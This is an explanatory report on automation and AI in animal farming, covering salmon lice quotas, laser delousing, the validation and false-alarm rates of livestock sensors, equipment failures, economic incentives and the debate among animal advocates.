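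In June 2026 scientists from several institutions advised the government on how many lice would be acceptable. According to Havforskningsinstituttet's *Lusekvote* (2026), the goal is for lice to kill less than 10% of wild fish. The scientists recommend limiting adult female lice instead of larvae, because farms can count adults directly and regulators could enforce the limit more easily. The number of larvae is more closely tied to the harm, but it has to be calculated. Adult females also produce more larvae in warmer water, so a limit on adults has to account for temperature separately. The advice draws partly on Veterinærinstituttet's *Sammenheng lusemengde i oppdrettsanlegg og luseindusert dødelighet hos postsmolt av villaks* (2026), which calculates, for each area, the share of smolts that would die at a given number of farm lice.

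For salmon, the acceptable number of adult female lice in a production area at any time ranges from about 0.9 million to 4 million. Sea trout need a much lower limit, 0.08 to 1.25 million, because they stay in the fjords for weeks while salmon swim quickly out to sea. The present spring cap allows 6.9 million in an area with 43 sites of average size. The cap alone is too loose to reach the goal, though farms in many areas keep their counts well below it. Protecting salmon would require lower lice levels from western Norway up to the Trondheimsfjord, and protecting sea trout would require them along almost the whole coast.

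The areas may change too. Havforskningsinstituttet's *Foreslår å regulere oppdrett i 28 område* (2026) proposes replacing the present 13 with 28, as a compromise on size. In it, the researcher Pål Næverlid Sævik explains that the present areas are so large that moving lice between fjords within an area can seriously affect wild fish. Smaller areas would prevent this, but larvae drift a long way, so very small areas would mostly receive lice from their neighbours.

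Under a quota on total lice, farms could comply by keeping fewer fish, using closed cages that keep larvae out, putting larger smolts to sea or delousing more often. Farms would still have reason to delouse repeatedly unless injured and dead fish also cost them money, which is why the levy matters. The government has a separate target of about 5% mortality for all farmed fish. Fewer than 6% of the salmon production cycles completed between 2021 and 2025 had mortality that low.

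A levy would also make it more profitable to record a dead fish as "other" or to send a dying one to slaughter. The Veterinary Institute therefore wants a common standard for calculating mortality before the government regulates mortality. Even an accurate death count would leave out salmon that survive six delousings with damaged gills, so the institute recommends combining mortality with other measures of health and welfare.

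### What software decides

Most of the important decisions in this system belong to people. Software acts mainly inside the cages.

| Decision | Who or what makes it |
|---|---|
| How many lice a farmed fish may carry | The government, by regulation |
| Whether an area may grow | The ministry, using models and expert advice |
| How many lice the fish have this week | Staff who examine a sample, or software that analyses camera images |
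| Whether and how to delouse | The farm, with a prescription from a veterinarian or fish health biologist |
| Where to aim a laser at a louse | Software, without anyone approving each shot |
| How much to feed | Staff, increasingly with software |

Laser delousing leaves the most decisions to software. Cameras in the cage film passing salmon, and when the software recognizes a louse, it fires a laser pulse at it. The fish don't have to be crowded or pumped, so the method could avoid much of the harm of ordinary delousing. Fish health workers told Moldal and colleagues that lasers can delay the delousing season and lengthen the time between treatments. The lasers work best on adult female lice, and when there are few lice. Algae and runoff from rivers blur the images, and a related species of louse makes targeting harder.

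The lasers may also injure the fish. In preliminary results from commercial cages, salmon kept with lasers had significantly more bleeding in the eyes, though most of it was mild. Some fish health workers also reported more severe cataracts in one eye, and salmon that avoided the beam. Stray shots could explain the eye damage, but the cause isn't yet certain. A farm that judged its lasers only by lice counts could miss these problems.

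Errors in counting software can affect fish. A farm may delouse unnecessarily if the software counts too many lice, while an undercount lets more larvae reach wild fish. Automatic counters still have trouble with lice attached to the skin and with small mobile ones. The cap applies only to adult females, but farms can use the younger stages to predict how many adults to expect in the following weeks. In 2025, farms that checked their laser systems' data against manual counts got a better picture of both the number of lice and their stages.

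Feeding is more routine. Computer-controlled machines blow pellets through pipes into the cages while staff watch on underwater cameras, and some systems can adjust the rate automatically when pellets sink uneaten. The lice rules don't cover how much to feed, but poor feeding can still harm welfare. In tanks for young salmon, fish health workers linked it to stress and to fish biting each other's fins and gill covers, a kind of harm that the tilapia simulations left out. The workers also complained of equipment that spreads feed unevenly.

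People, not software, order delousing, and a veterinarian or fish health biologist has to judge whether the treatment is necessary and whether the fish can tolerate it. This should protect fish that are too weak for treatment, but these professionals depend on the farms for work. In a 2025 survey by Tekna, a Norwegian trade union, one in three feared losing assignments if they disagreed with a farmer about the need to delouse, up from one in four in 2023. In another recent survey, only 43% felt that fish farming companies acted on their advice.

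## Monitoring: sensor validation studies and equipment failures

Norway's lice limits depend on counts that farms make themselves. Any welfare limit on farm software has a similar weakness, because someone has to measure the animals to check whether the software complies. Large farms increasingly use sensors for this. Sensors can run all night, but they record movement, sound or heat, from which people have to infer welfare.

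### From signal to welfare

A sensor on a cow's leg records acceleration many times a second. Software classifies the readings as behaviours, such as lying down, then compares the day's lying time with the cow's usual pattern and sends an alert that she may be lame. The farmer reads the alert and concludes that she is in pain. Any of these steps can fail even if the one before it was accurate.

| What the sensor records | What people infer | What else can cause the same reading |
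|---|---|---|
| Gait, from a camera over a walkway | Lameness | A wet floor; a cow in a hurry |
| Sound, from a microphone in the barn | Coughing or distress | Dust; noise from fans and feeders |
| Temperature, from a thermal camera or a capsule in the stomach | Fever | Sunlight or dirt on the skin; a drink of cold water |
| Activity, from a collar, ear tag or leg band | Illness, lameness or discomfort | A change in feeding time; a cow in heat |
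| Face, from a camera at the feeder | Pain or fear | Flies; chewing |

Lying time is hard to interpret as a measure of welfare. *A Systematic Review on Commercially Available and Validated Sensor Technologies* (Stygar, Gómez and colleagues, 2021), which covers sensors for dairy cattle, reports that lame cows may lie down for longer and cows with mastitis for less time. Cows on pasture also lie down for longer than cows in cubicles, because they are more comfortable. A long lying time can therefore be a good or a bad sign, and a cow with both lameness and mastitis might lie down for a normal amount of time. Software needs health and milking records to tell these cases apart.

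The early steps in this chain are much more reliable than the later ones. Stygar and colleagues set a high standard, roughly a correlation, sensitivity or specificity above 0.9. Several products met it for lying and rumination (chewing the cud), but every tool that judged a cow's health or body condition fell short on at least one measure.

Animals' feelings are even harder to monitor. *A Systematic Review on Validated Precision Livestock Farming Technologies for Pig Production* (Gómez, Stygar and colleagues, 2021) identified the lack of technologies for assessing pigs' emotional states as an important gap. Software that infers emotions from faces is trained on images labelled by people, who often disagree about the labels. *AI for One Welfare* (Foris, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) gives ear position as an example of an indicator on which observers may agree poorly.

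### How many sensors have passed an outside test

*External validation* means testing a sensor on different animals from those its makers used to develop it, usually in a different herd. Without such a test, a program may have learned the peculiarities of one barn. Reviewers have searched for published tests of products already on sale:

| Products | Number on sale | With a published external validation |
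|---|---|---|
| Dairy cattle sensors (Stygar and colleagues) | 129 | 14% |
| Pig sensors (Gómez and colleagues) | 83 | 5% |
| Slaughterhouse systems | 20 | 5 systems |

The last row comes from *Opportunities for Regulatory Authorities to Assess Animal-Based Measures at the Slaughterhouse* (2023), which adds that neither scientists nor regulators have agreed on how accurate such a system must be.

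Even "external" tests are often undemanding. In a third of the dairy studies, at least one author had helped develop the product or worked for its maker, and two-thirds of the studies took place on research farms. Collars were the most common way to attach an activity sensor, but few of the validation results came from collar-mounted sensors.

The cattle and pig searches date from 2020, and the market has changed since. A missing study also doesn't prove that a sensor is bad. Testing a disease alarm is expensive because it requires veterinary examinations and blood or milk samples from many animals. Companies may also keep their own tests private. But farmers and regulators who can't see a test can't tell a good product from a bad one.

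Later reviews found similar problems. Garrido, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Can We Reliably Detect Respiratory Diseases through Precision Farming?*, found few detectors that had performed well in the field when checked against a reliable reference test. *Precision Livestock Farming and Biomedical Engineering* (2026) reports that programs often exceed 95% accuracy on laboratory data but lose 10 to 15% on real farms or independent data because of changing light, background noise and moving animals.

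Few automated monitoring systems for laying hens are available to validate. *Integrated Welfare Monitoring in Laying Hens* (Willems, Canon and colleagues, 2026) reviews 611 articles and cites an estimate that 96% of poultry monitoring systems are still prototypes. In the reviewed articles, researchers measured pecking, feather damage and aggression 471 times, but only once automatically. Piling, in which hens crowd on top of one another and can suffocate, appeared 15 times, also with one automated measurement. Yet in a survey of British free-range farms cited in the review, nearly 60% of managers reported smothering in their previous flock, with an average of about 25 deaths per incident.

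An average accuracy can also hide failure on the animals that most need attention. One commercial camera scored body condition reliably in cows of average build, but not in thin or fat ones. *Application of precision livestock farming* (Sani, van der Voort and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 151 dairy sensor systems, and the best lameness result was a sensitivity of 97% and a specificity of 98%. That system distinguished healthy cows from severely lame ones, which is easy enough that a farmer could usually do it unaided. Mildly lame cows would benefit most from an early warning.

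### Why most alarms can be false

*Sensitivity* is the share of lame cows that a detector flags, and *specificity* is the share of sound cows that it leaves alone. Suppose a farm has 1,000 cows, 10% of them lame, and a detector with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. It flags 80 of the 100 lame cows. It also flags 10% of the 900 sound cows, which is 90 more. Only 80 of the 170 alarms, or 47%, are correct. In general, if p is the share of animals with the problem,

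share of alarms that are correct = p × sensitivity / [p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)]

The answer depends heavily on p. The third and fourth rows of this table use performance figures within the ranges Sani and colleagues report for mastitis, and assume that 1% of the herd has a new case.

| Detector, in a herd of 1,000 | True alarms | False alarms | Cases missed | Alarms correct |
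|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lameness, 10% lame (80% sensitivity, 90% specificity) | 80 | 90 | 20 | 47% |
| Same detector, 2% lame | 16 | 98 | 4 | 14% |
| Mastitis, 1% ill (90%, 94%) | 9 | 59 | 1 | 13% |
| Mastitis, 1% ill (50%, 99.8%) | 5 | 2 | 5 | 71% |

A larger share of the alarms are false when the target is rare, as with the starfish-killing submarine. The choice between the detectors in the last two rows is awkward because one flags 59 healthy cows and the other misses half the sick ones.

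Waiting for a second alarm helps if the errors are independent from day to day. In the first row, requiring alarms on two consecutive days would flag 64 lame cows and 9 sound ones, so 88% of the flagged cows would be lame. But it would miss 36 lame cows, and the errors may not be independent, because a sound cow with an unusual walk would probably trigger the alarm on both days.

Testing on a balanced set of examples can be misleading, as a study by Foris and colleagues illustrates. They asked GPT-4o, a general-purpose model now well behind the leading ones, to classify parts of a cow as clean or dirty from photographs. With the background and the rest of the cow removed, it was right about hind legs 71% of the time. It identified every dirty leg but called more than half of the clean ones dirty. Half of the test photographs showed dirty legs. In a herd where only 10% of cows had dirty legs,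 about one in six of its "dirty" labels would be correct. These rates are rough because the test used eight photographs per body part.

False alarms also lead people to stop responding. *Twelve Threats of Precision Livestock Farming (PLF) for Animal Welfare* (Tuyttens, Molento and Benaissa, 2022) cites a study in which dairy farmers checked the cow after only 21% of disease alerts. They were more likely to check when there were fewer than 20 alerts a day, when the cow was close to calving, and on weekdays. With 80% sensitivity, the lameness detector would flag 80 of the 100 lame cows, but farmers who checked 21% of its alarms at random would examine only 17 of the lame cows. Makers can raise the alarm threshold to keep the number of alarms manageable, but Foris and colleagues warn that the system may then miss real problems.

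### When software acts on the alarm

A farmer who checks a sound cow loses a few minutes, but if the alarm automatically opens a gate, cuts a ration or orders a treatment, all 90 false alarms affect a cow. Sani and colleagues reviewed 151 systems and found none that recommended or carried out decisions, although they note that commercial systems that do so may exist outside the scientific literature. *A Framework for Transparency in Precision Livestock Farming* (2023) calls a system that operates without human guidance a *closed loop*. Barn ventilation has worked this way for decades, but the thermometer that controls it is far more reliable than a lameness camera.

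Whether to close the loop depends on the action. Suppose acting helps a lame cow by an amount B and harms a sound one by an amount C. Acting on every alarm does more good than harm only if

true alarms × B > false alarms × C

B has to be at least 1.1 times C if 10% of the herd is lame, and more than 6 times C if 2% is lame. Sorting a cow into a pen where a person will examine her the same morning could easily meet that requirement, but sending her to slaughter could not, because C would then be the loss of her life.

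Automation can also make a detector look better than it is. If the software orders hoof treatment for all 170 flagged cows, the 90 sound ones will walk normally the following week. The records will list them as successful treatments unless somebody examined them before treatment. If engineers then retrain the detector on those records, its false alarms will count as correct detections. The 20 lame cows it missed won't appear in the records. To find such errors, a farm has to examine some animals at random, including ones the software didn't flag.

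### The twelve threats and the replies to them

Tuyttens and colleagues wrote their paper to balance the optimism about farm sensors. They list twelve ways the technology could make animals' lives worse, but don't claim that all are likely.

| Where the harm would arise | Threats |
|---|---|
| In the equipment | Technical failure; harm from wearing or adapting to devices; poor validation; measuring what is easy instead of what matters |
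| In the farmer's work | Too much or too little trust in the system; less time with the animals; loss of husbandry skills |
| In the design of farms | Housing that suits the sensors; more intensive farming |
| In society's attitudes | Wider gaps in concern between species; animals treated more as instruments; more animal products eaten |

The evidence is best for the first group. In one project, researchers had to redesign a tracking tag for chickens because it changed their behaviour and later injured them. Red mites then colonized the new version, and the birds needed frequent treatment. In the Netherlands, some dairy herds began to avoid part of their barn for unexplained reasons. The risk factors included robotic milking and recent construction, but these associations can't show which equipment, if any, the cows disliked.

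The fourth threat, measuring what is easy, is the most directly relevant to written objectives. Software often learns what is normal from the average animal and flags departures from it. If a quarter of a flock walks badly, as in the British broiler survey, walking badly is close to normal by that standard. Buller, Blokhuis and colleagues (2020) similarly argue in *Animal Welfare Management in a Digital World* that health and productivity could come to define welfare if sensors continue to focus on them.

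Supporters mainly reply by pointing to the limits of the monitoring that sensors would replace. *Precision livestock farming* (2026) argues that herds have grown too large for anyone to assess each animal, so problems often go unnoticed, while welfare audits are occasional and expensive. This is a strong argument against anyone who assumes the alternative is an attentive farmer. Even *PLF could it drive the livestock sector in the wrong direction*, a critique by the campaign group Compassion in World Farming, grants that sensors can catch disease, poor walking and broken feeders or drinkers early.

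The reply is weaker against the ninth threat, because herd size isn't fixed. If sensors let one worker look after twice as many cows, an owner under price pressure may buy more cows. Tuyttens and colleagues add that machines tend to take over the neutral or pleasant contact with animals, such as feeding and milking, and leave people to vaccinate and move them, which may make the animals more afraid of people. They accept that workers could instead spend the saved time on animals that need care.

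People's views on whether sensors distance caretakers from animals vary with their roles. *US Swine Industry Stakeholder Perceptions of Precision Livestock Farming Technology* (2023) asked people connected with pig farming to rank 30 statements. Developers and large-scale farmers firmly rejected the claim that the technology can disconnect caretakers from pigs and make them care less. The claim had come from potential users who work off the farm, and they stood by it. Developers and large-scale farmers know the equipment better, but they also have a financial interest in it.

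Data on the animals would be more conclusive than opinions. Kleen and Guatteo (2023), in *Precision Livestock Farming*, think the technology may bring progress, but found little scientific evidence that using it has had an effect. A direct test would give sensors to a randomly chosen half of a large group of farms and have outside assessors score the animals on all of them.

### Three systems on British and American farms

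Some monitoring has now reached commercial farms, mostly as advice to people.

| System | What it measures | Who uses the results | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cameras on Marks and Spencer's dairy farms | Mobility, body condition, lying and feeding time, social contact | Farmers and vets | Farmers change bedding, feeding times or stalls |
| Microphones in Noble Foods' hen houses | Calls and activity of the flock | Researchers and farmers, in a trial | Possible early warning; not yet established |
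| Cameras over broiler flocks | Patterns of movement across the flock | Farmers | Early warning; the farmer looks for the cause |

Marks and Spencer (M&S), a British retailer, announced in August 2026 that cameras would monitor the cows on all 46 farms that supply its milk. CattleEye's software builds a profile of each cow and combines several behaviours into a "cow comfort score", according to DairyReporter's *M&S backs AI-powered herd monitoring as part of dairy welfare drive* (2026). In earlier trials, farmers used lying times to adjust bedding for individual cows, and some changed their stalls. These changes are beneficial if the cows rest better, but a single score can hide a bad result on one measure when the others are good.

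FarmingUK's *AI welfare cameras rolled out across 46 M&S dairy farms* (2026) reports M&S's claim that the algorithm performs as well as a trained welfare assessor. That would be an advance on the products in the 2021 review, none of which outperformed a human observer at scoring gait. The significance of the result would still depend on which cows were tested and how many of them were mildly lame. M&S has not said how many cows the cameras will cover or whether farmers will pay for them. Independent vets will continue to visit the farms.

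The hen project is at an earlier stage. Noble Foods, an egg company, is running a two-year test of microphones on a free-range farm in East Yorkshire and in one of its own barns, according to FarmingUK's *AI trial listens for early welfare warnings in laying hens* (2026). The partners want to know whether changes in the hens' calls reveal problems early enough to be useful. They call the system the "Happy-o-Meter", but nobody has yet shown which sounds mean that a flock is content.

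The broiler cameras have the longest research record. A system called OPTICFLOCK uses ordinary security cameras and a small computer on the farm, according to the University of Oxford's *Smart farming & artificial intelligence*. It measures how much each part of the image moves, rather than tracking individual birds, and calculates four statistics: the average movement, how much it varies, how lopsided the distribution is, and how many extreme values it has. Healthy flocks and flocks with many lame birds should produce different patterns. *Optical flow, flock behaviour and broiler chicken welfare*, a study by the system's developers, compared these statistics with deaths and hock burns in 74 flocks in Britain and Switzerland.

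*The benefits of smart farming* (Dawkins, Ellwood and colleagues, 2025), from the same group, reports that the cameras indicate welfare problems earlier and more accurately. *How Smart Camera Technology Can Benefit Chickens And Farmers* (Church, 2026) notes that incomplete records cut the American part of the study to 34 flocks, and that the system can't determine whether a problem began in the house or at the hatchery. The system could also miss a suffering minority in a flock that looks healthy. An earlier study, *Groups and Individuals* (Gebhardt-Henrich, Stratmann and Dawkins, 2021), is somewhat reassuring because it found that flock patterns were related to how individual birds behaved when tested separately. People who developed the system took part in all of these studies, so an outside group should repeat them.

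Limited coverage can also bias monitoring. AgriFutures' *Camera technology offers new vision for chicken welfare* describes a system in which each camera records about 1,000 birds a day and software extrapolates to a flock of 40,000 to 50,000. The sample is large enough if it is random, but it may underrepresent lame birds, because a bird that can barely walk may spend the day against a wall, out of view.

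### Keeping the check separate from the target

Donnelly, Ellwood and colleagues (2026), in *Increased activity in broiler chickens is associated with better feed conversion*, measured activity in 34 commercial flocks and found that the more active ones needed no more feed per kilogram of growth. This counters farmers' worry that livelier birds burn more feed, and makes activity attractive as a goal. Dawkins (2024), in *Active walking in broiler chickens*, proposes sustained, normal walking as both a measure of welfare and a goal for smart farming. This is a sensible goal for farmers and breeders, because a bird has to be reasonably healthy to walk well, but giving a controller a camera-based walking score to maximize would be riskier.

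A flock's activity score becomes a less useful check on the birds' health when a controller adjusts conditions to keep the score at a target. Part of the risk is Goodhart's law, since the controller might startle the birds to raise the score, but the score loses value even if this never happens. Suppose the controller brightens the lights whenever the birds slow down. If their legs get worse, the lights get brighter and the score stays level, so an inspector who looks only at the score will think the flock is healthy. The lighting record would reveal the problem, which is a reason to require farms to log what their controllers do as well as what they measure.

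An independent check uses a measurement that the controller can't observe and can influence only by improving the animals' condition. Burns on birds' feet and hocks, assessed at the slaughterhouse, nearly meet this standard. They take weeks to develop, so a farm can't remove them the night before slaughter. Cameras can photograph nearly every bird. *Validation of an automated system for at-slaughter assessment of footpad dermatitis* (2026) tested one such system with images from a French slaughterhouse that processes 12,000 birds an hour and a Polish one that processes 15,000.

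Slaughterhouse findings leave out birds that died on the farm and provide no information about fear or boredom. They also depend on who controls the images. Where one company owns both the birds and the slaughterhouse, a regulator would need access to the original images and the power to re-score a random sample.

Unannounced visits can catch some of what sensors miss, because an inspector can smell the air, watch the birds walk and see whether they flee. Surprise matters because a farm with a week's warning can spread fresh litter and cull its lame birds. However, inspectors examine only a sample of the flock, so they can miss uncommon problems. If 3% of a flock can barely walk, an inspector who examines 100 birds at random has about a 5% chance of seeing none of them. If only 0.5% can barely walk, the chance is 61%, even though that is 150 birds in a flock of 30,000.

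Inspectors and sensors are therefore more useful together. If M&S's vets scored a random group of cows before looking at the camera's scores, they would also be checking the camera. The order matters because a vet who sees the camera's scores first may simply agree with them.

### When the equipment fails

The worst monitoring errors happen when a machine that keeps animals alive stops and nobody finds out. Auburn University, for example, describes producers who lost every bird in a house after a thunderstorm. Tuyttens and colleagues list power cuts, software bugs, broken hardware and lost signals among the causes of such failures. Dust and ammonia damage equipment, and insects, spiders and rodents can block sensors or ruin parts. Farmers often can't repair the system themselves. A study of Danish cattle and pig farms identified technology breakdown as a risk factor for neglect.

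If the fans stop in a modern broiler house on a hot day, the grower may have well under an hour to respond. Suppose a house of 2,000 square metres with a 3-metre ceiling holds 30,000 nearly full-grown birds, and each adds about 10 watts of heat to the air, for a total of 300 kilowatts. Warming that much air by 1 °C takes about 7.2 megajoules, so without the fans the temperature would at first rise by 1 °C every 24 seconds. Walls, litter and leaks slow this warming.

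European law addresses this danger in Council Directive 98/58/EC, which dates from 1998 and sets minimum standards for farm animals in general. Its main duties on equipment are these:

- Someone must inspect animals at least once a day if their welfare depends on frequent human attention.
- Someone must also inspect automated equipment that is essential to the animals' health and well-being at least once a day. The farm must repair any defect immediately or protect the animals in the meantime.
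- If animals depend on artificial ventilation, the farm must have a backup that supplies enough fresh air, and an alarm that gives warning of a breakdown. The farm must test the alarm regularly.

A daily inspection can catch a worn fan belt but is too infrequent to save a flock that overheats within an hour, so the backup and the alarm matter most. The directive doesn't define "regularly" or set a time limit for responding to the alarm.

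Rare failures add up across an industry. Suppose the power to a house fails twice a year, the generator fails to start one time in 50, and the alarm fails one time in 50. If these failures are independent, all three coincide about once in 1,250 years. Among 10,000 such houses, that is eight disasters a year, affecting 240,000 birds if each house holds 30,000. The failures may well not be independent, however. Lightning can damage the generator's controls and the alarm at once, and an alarm that relies on the farm's internet connection may be useless in a power cut. A battery-powered alarm with its own thermometer and phone link avoids the most obvious shared causes of failure.

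Failed monitoring equipment is easier to miss than a stopped fan because its output can look normal. A dead microphone picks up no coughing, and an ammonia sensor stuck at 12 parts per million shows acceptable air whatever the real level. Capsules that measure acidity in a cow's stomach lose accuracy after around 40 days, according to Stygar and colleagues. Tuyttens and colleagues recommend alarms that signal faults in the monitoring system itself, such as a lost connection. Software can also flag a reading that hasn't changed for hours, since real barn air always varies a little. A controller that loses a sensor should switch to a safe setting, such as more ventilation than it calculates is necessary, and call a person.

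The backup requirement covers only artificial ventilation, not feeding systems or milking robots. The directive's detailed standards don't apply to fish, although fish in a crowded tank on land can suffocate quickly if the pumps or the oxygen supply fail.

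## Surveys, economics and law: what drives and limits deployment

European law requires an alarm in barns that depend on fans, but farmers can choose whether to buy a camera that checks cows for lameness. They buy one if it seems likely to pay for itself or if a customer insists on it. The animals have no say, although they bear much of the harm when a system is badly made. Baxter, Reeves and colleagues (2025), in *Ethical concerns of Artificial Intelligence (AI) applications in livestock farming*, warn that poorly designed wearable sensors can injure animals or change their behaviour.

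### Who buys the systems

Goldgaber and Mandalika (2025) report in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Automation in Digital Agriculture* that experts name efficiency and lower labour costs as the main reasons for automating farms. Ryan and Blok, of Wageningen in the Netherlands, heard much the same when they surveyed 11 specialists, none of them farmers, for a scenario of European animal farming in 2032. Seven expected health and welfare monitoring to be a main use of AI, but only two of the 11 named better health and welfare as a driver of adoption, while five named economics and efficiency. Six saw a lack of added value as a barrier, and five mentioned start-up costs.

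Figures on actual use are rough. In the United States, 27% of farmers used some form of precision agriculture in 2023, according to government data cited by Li, but the data combine crops with livestock. The share was above 50% in Nebraska and Iowa. Nationally, 31% of farmers owned no computer and 15% had no internet access. In a South Dakota State University poll of Midwestern farmers, cost was the biggest worry about livestock monitoring, followed by data privacy.

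Cost matters less to large farms, which can spread it over more animals. Privacy may matter more to them, because animal advocates often choose them for undercover investigations. Li counts six states that have passed laws against recording on farms since 2011, and asks why owners who want such laws would install cameras themselves. Start-ups respond to the privacy concern by promising that nobody, including the start-up, will see the data without the farm's permission, which makes the cameras easier to sell but less useful to inspectors.

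Investors have also become more cautious. At an industry meeting that Li attended in March 2024, a panel reported that venture capital for farm technology had fallen from over $50 billion in 2021 to $15 billion in 2023, with the largest drop in technology for animals. Venture capitalists usually want their money back within two or three years, but a livestock company may need ten years to return it.

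### What the farm gets paid for

How a farm earns money largely determines how it sets its controllers. Suppose a chicken company pays its growers by weight, and one grower raises flocks of 30,000. Drier litter would cost the grower $300 per flock in heating and bedding, and would reduce the share of birds with burned feet from 30% to 10%, sparing 6,000 birds. If drier litter doesn't change the birds' weight, the grower loses $300, so a controller that maximizes the grower's income will leave the litter damp. A bonus of more than 5 cents for each bird with sound feet would reverse the decision. Like any penalty weight, the bonus may become too small if the price of propane rises.

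Buyers can also impose a constraint. In 2021, Red Tractor, a British certification scheme that covers 95% of the country's milk, barred dairy farms from routinely killing male calves, which produce no milk and little beef. Li heard from an investor that sales of sexed semen, which yields mostly female calves, then rose steeply. It now makes up 75% of dairy semen sales in Britain. Companies had sold it since the 1990s, so the rule seems to have created demand that the technology alone had not. However, this is one investor's account, and farms could also have complied by rearing unwanted calves as cheaply as possible.

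Walmart requires its fresh pork suppliers to have video monitoring on sow farms and to accept unannounced, independent third-party video audits. A farm under such a rule has to consider what an auditor will see in addition to the pigs' weight. Monitoring also costs money, and American pork farmers lost an average of $31.57 per pig in 2023. Li reports that the market power of the large meat processors makes it hard for farmers to keep any profit. If a retailer raises its standards without raising its prices, it passes the cost to farms that may be unable to afford it.

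Insurance and government compensation can reduce what farms spend on prevention. Suppose a bird flu outbreak would cost a farm $1.5 million, and a monitoring system that costs $10,000 a year would cut the yearly risk from 2% to 1%. The system saves $15,000 a year on average, so it is worth buying. If the government compensates the farm for 75% of the loss, the farm itself saves only $3,750 a year and won't buy the system. Li reports that the US government paid egg and poultry producers over $1 billion in such compensation in two years. Without compensation, farmers might hide outbreaks, so abolishing it could make matters worse. A government or insurer could instead pay in full only if the farm had taken agreed precautions.

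### When better monitoring means more animals

A system that reduces disease also makes crowding cheaper. A simple model shows how far this could cancel the benefit to the birds. Let profit per square metre of barn be

m·d − c·d²

where d is the number of birds per square metre, m is what the farm earns on a healthy bird, and c measures how quickly disease costs rise with crowding. The disease loss per bird is c·d, so each extra bird also makes the others more expensive. The farm adds birds until the next one would bring in nothing, which happens at

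d = m/(2c)

At that density, the expected disease loss per bird is c × m/(2c) = m/2. Because c cancels out, better disease control doesn't change this loss. If monitoring halves c, the farm doubles the density, so the total loss doubles. The table uses invented values, with m at 60 cents and c falling from 3 cents to 1.5.

| | Birds per m² | Disease loss per bird | Disease loss per m² | Profit per m² |
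|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before monitoring | 10 | 30 cents | $3.00 | $3.00 |
| After, no density cap | 20 | 30 cents | $6.00 | $6.00 |
| After, cap of 15 | 15 | 22.5 cents | $3.38 | $5.63 |
| After, cap of 10 | 10 | 15 cents | $1.50 | $4.50 |

A cap at the old density of 10 gives the birds the whole reduction in disease. The farm still gains $1.50 per square metre, so it will buy the system if it costs less than that. With a cap of 15, each bird is better off but the total loss rises slightly, and it falls only if the cap is below about 14. Monitoring also gives the farm a new reason to lobby for a higher cap. Without monitoring, a cap of 10 costs the farm nothing because it would choose 10 anyway. With monitoring, the first bird above the cap would be worth 30 cents to the farm.

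The doubling depends on several assumptions. If each bird's disease loss rises with the square of density, halving c raises density and total loss by 41% instead of 100%, though the loss per bird still doesn't change. If every farm expands, chicken gets cheaper and m falls, and a fall of more than 29% makes the total loss lower than before. The model also assumes that heat, feeder space and the law don't keep the farm below the density it would choose.

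It also measures disease by its financial cost rather than by the suffering it causes. If monitoring doesn't prevent any illness but halves the cost of each case, perhaps by finding dead birds sooner, the farm still doubles its density. Each bird is then twice as likely to fall ill, and the number of cases per square metre quadruples.

Even with a density cap, cheaper production can increase the number of animals, because farmers can build more barns. Suppose monitoring lowers the price of chicken by 5% and people buy 0.7% more for each 1% fall in price. Sales rise by 3.5%, so total suffering falls only if each bird suffers at least 3.4% less. A system that really improves welfare should achieve that fairly easily. A change in the mix of species could matter more. If chicken became cheaper relative to beef and shoppers switched, replacing the 250 kilograms of meat from one steer would take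 about 140 chickens, at 1.8 kilograms each.

Direct evidence on the size of this rebound is scarce. Some rules deliberately link better conditions to expansion. EU law lets broiler houses with better air hold more birds, and Norway lets salmon farming grow where lice kill few wild fish. Ryan and Blok cite studies in which larger farms were more likely to adopt AI, but these can't show whether the technology made the farms grow. However, European farmers can't respond to monitoring by adding birds to a broiler house that is already at its legal maximum. The best test would be to give monitoring systems to randomly chosen farms and record the number of animals as well as their health.

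### The dispute among animal advocates

Advocates who want to restrict precision livestock farming rely heavily on the rebound argument. They reason that farms will buy mainly what lowers their costs, and lower costs mean more animals, so even a system that helps each animal may increase total suffering. They also want to act early, because stopping farms from buying equipment is easier than making them remove it. One proposal would ban large factory farms from using AI models above a certain size. Small farmers, who often can't afford such systems, might support it.

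A model's size is a poor measure of the harm it can do, since a very small program can help a farm crowd its birds. *The dangers of AI farming*, by Simoneau-Gilbert and Birch, rejects a complete ban on AI-assisted farming for a related reason. The law would have to distinguish it from farming with ordinary computers, which increasingly come with AI products installed.

They nevertheless share much of the worry. They argue that AI may benefit cage systems most, because workers now have to climb stacks four tiers high to find sick and dead broilers. Monitoring could improve welfare in cages and still lower average welfare if more birds end up in cages. Suppose cages score 2 out of 10 for welfare and barns score 6, and each holds half the birds, so the average is 4. If AI raises the cage score to 3 and the barn score stays at 6, but cages come to hold 80% of the birds, the average falls to 3.6.

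Simoneau-Gilbert and Birch propose four principles:

1. Companies may not use AI as a reason to raise maximum stocking densities, and it must not drive a shift towards cages.
2. Companies must publish which welfare problems their systems detect, how many, and what they do about them.
3. Companies must answer for problems that their systems detect and nobody treats. They may not make sensors less sensitive to reduce false alarms.
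4. Decisions that farmers now make must stay with farmers.

The density rule corresponds to the cap in the model and is probably the most important of the four. A company that installs no sensors has nothing to publish, so the duty to publish would need to come with a duty to monitor. Without the ban on less sensitive sensors, a company might be tempted to truthfully advertise a system that detects broken bones in hens while setting it to flag only the worst cases. But farmers ignore alarms when there are too many, so keeping every sensor at high sensitivity could leave more sick animals unexamined. Publishing the setting and checking a random sample of animals would deal with both problems. The principle on farmers' decisions protects their independence, but if applied strictly, it could stop a retailer from setting a minimum ventilation rate that a grower can't override.

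A more optimistic group expects AI to help the animal movement more than the industry. They argue that AI can add little to farms already close to the biological and physical limits of production, while campaigners depend on information, which AI makes cheaper to collect and analyse. AI could also speed up the development of meat substitutes. The best example so far of AI helping animals is AI4Animals, a project that used slaughterhouse footage from the Dutch pork company Vion. Its software flags pigs that lag behind, which may be injured, and pigs that show signs of consciousness after stunning. But Vion supplied the footage voluntarily, and a company with worse practices could refuse. It is also uncertain that AI can add little to farm production, since in the rebound model even a modest saving in disease costs makes more crowding profitable.

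*AI Is Coming to Factory Farms* (Payne, 2026) reports that new systems can detect pain in farm animals, and that critics expect them to strengthen the industry more than they improve it. Supporters and opponents of a ban largely agree that farms should publish welfare data, but they disagree about whether campaigning for a ban would add useful pressure or make publication harder to achieve.

### Industry's case and a scenario for 2032

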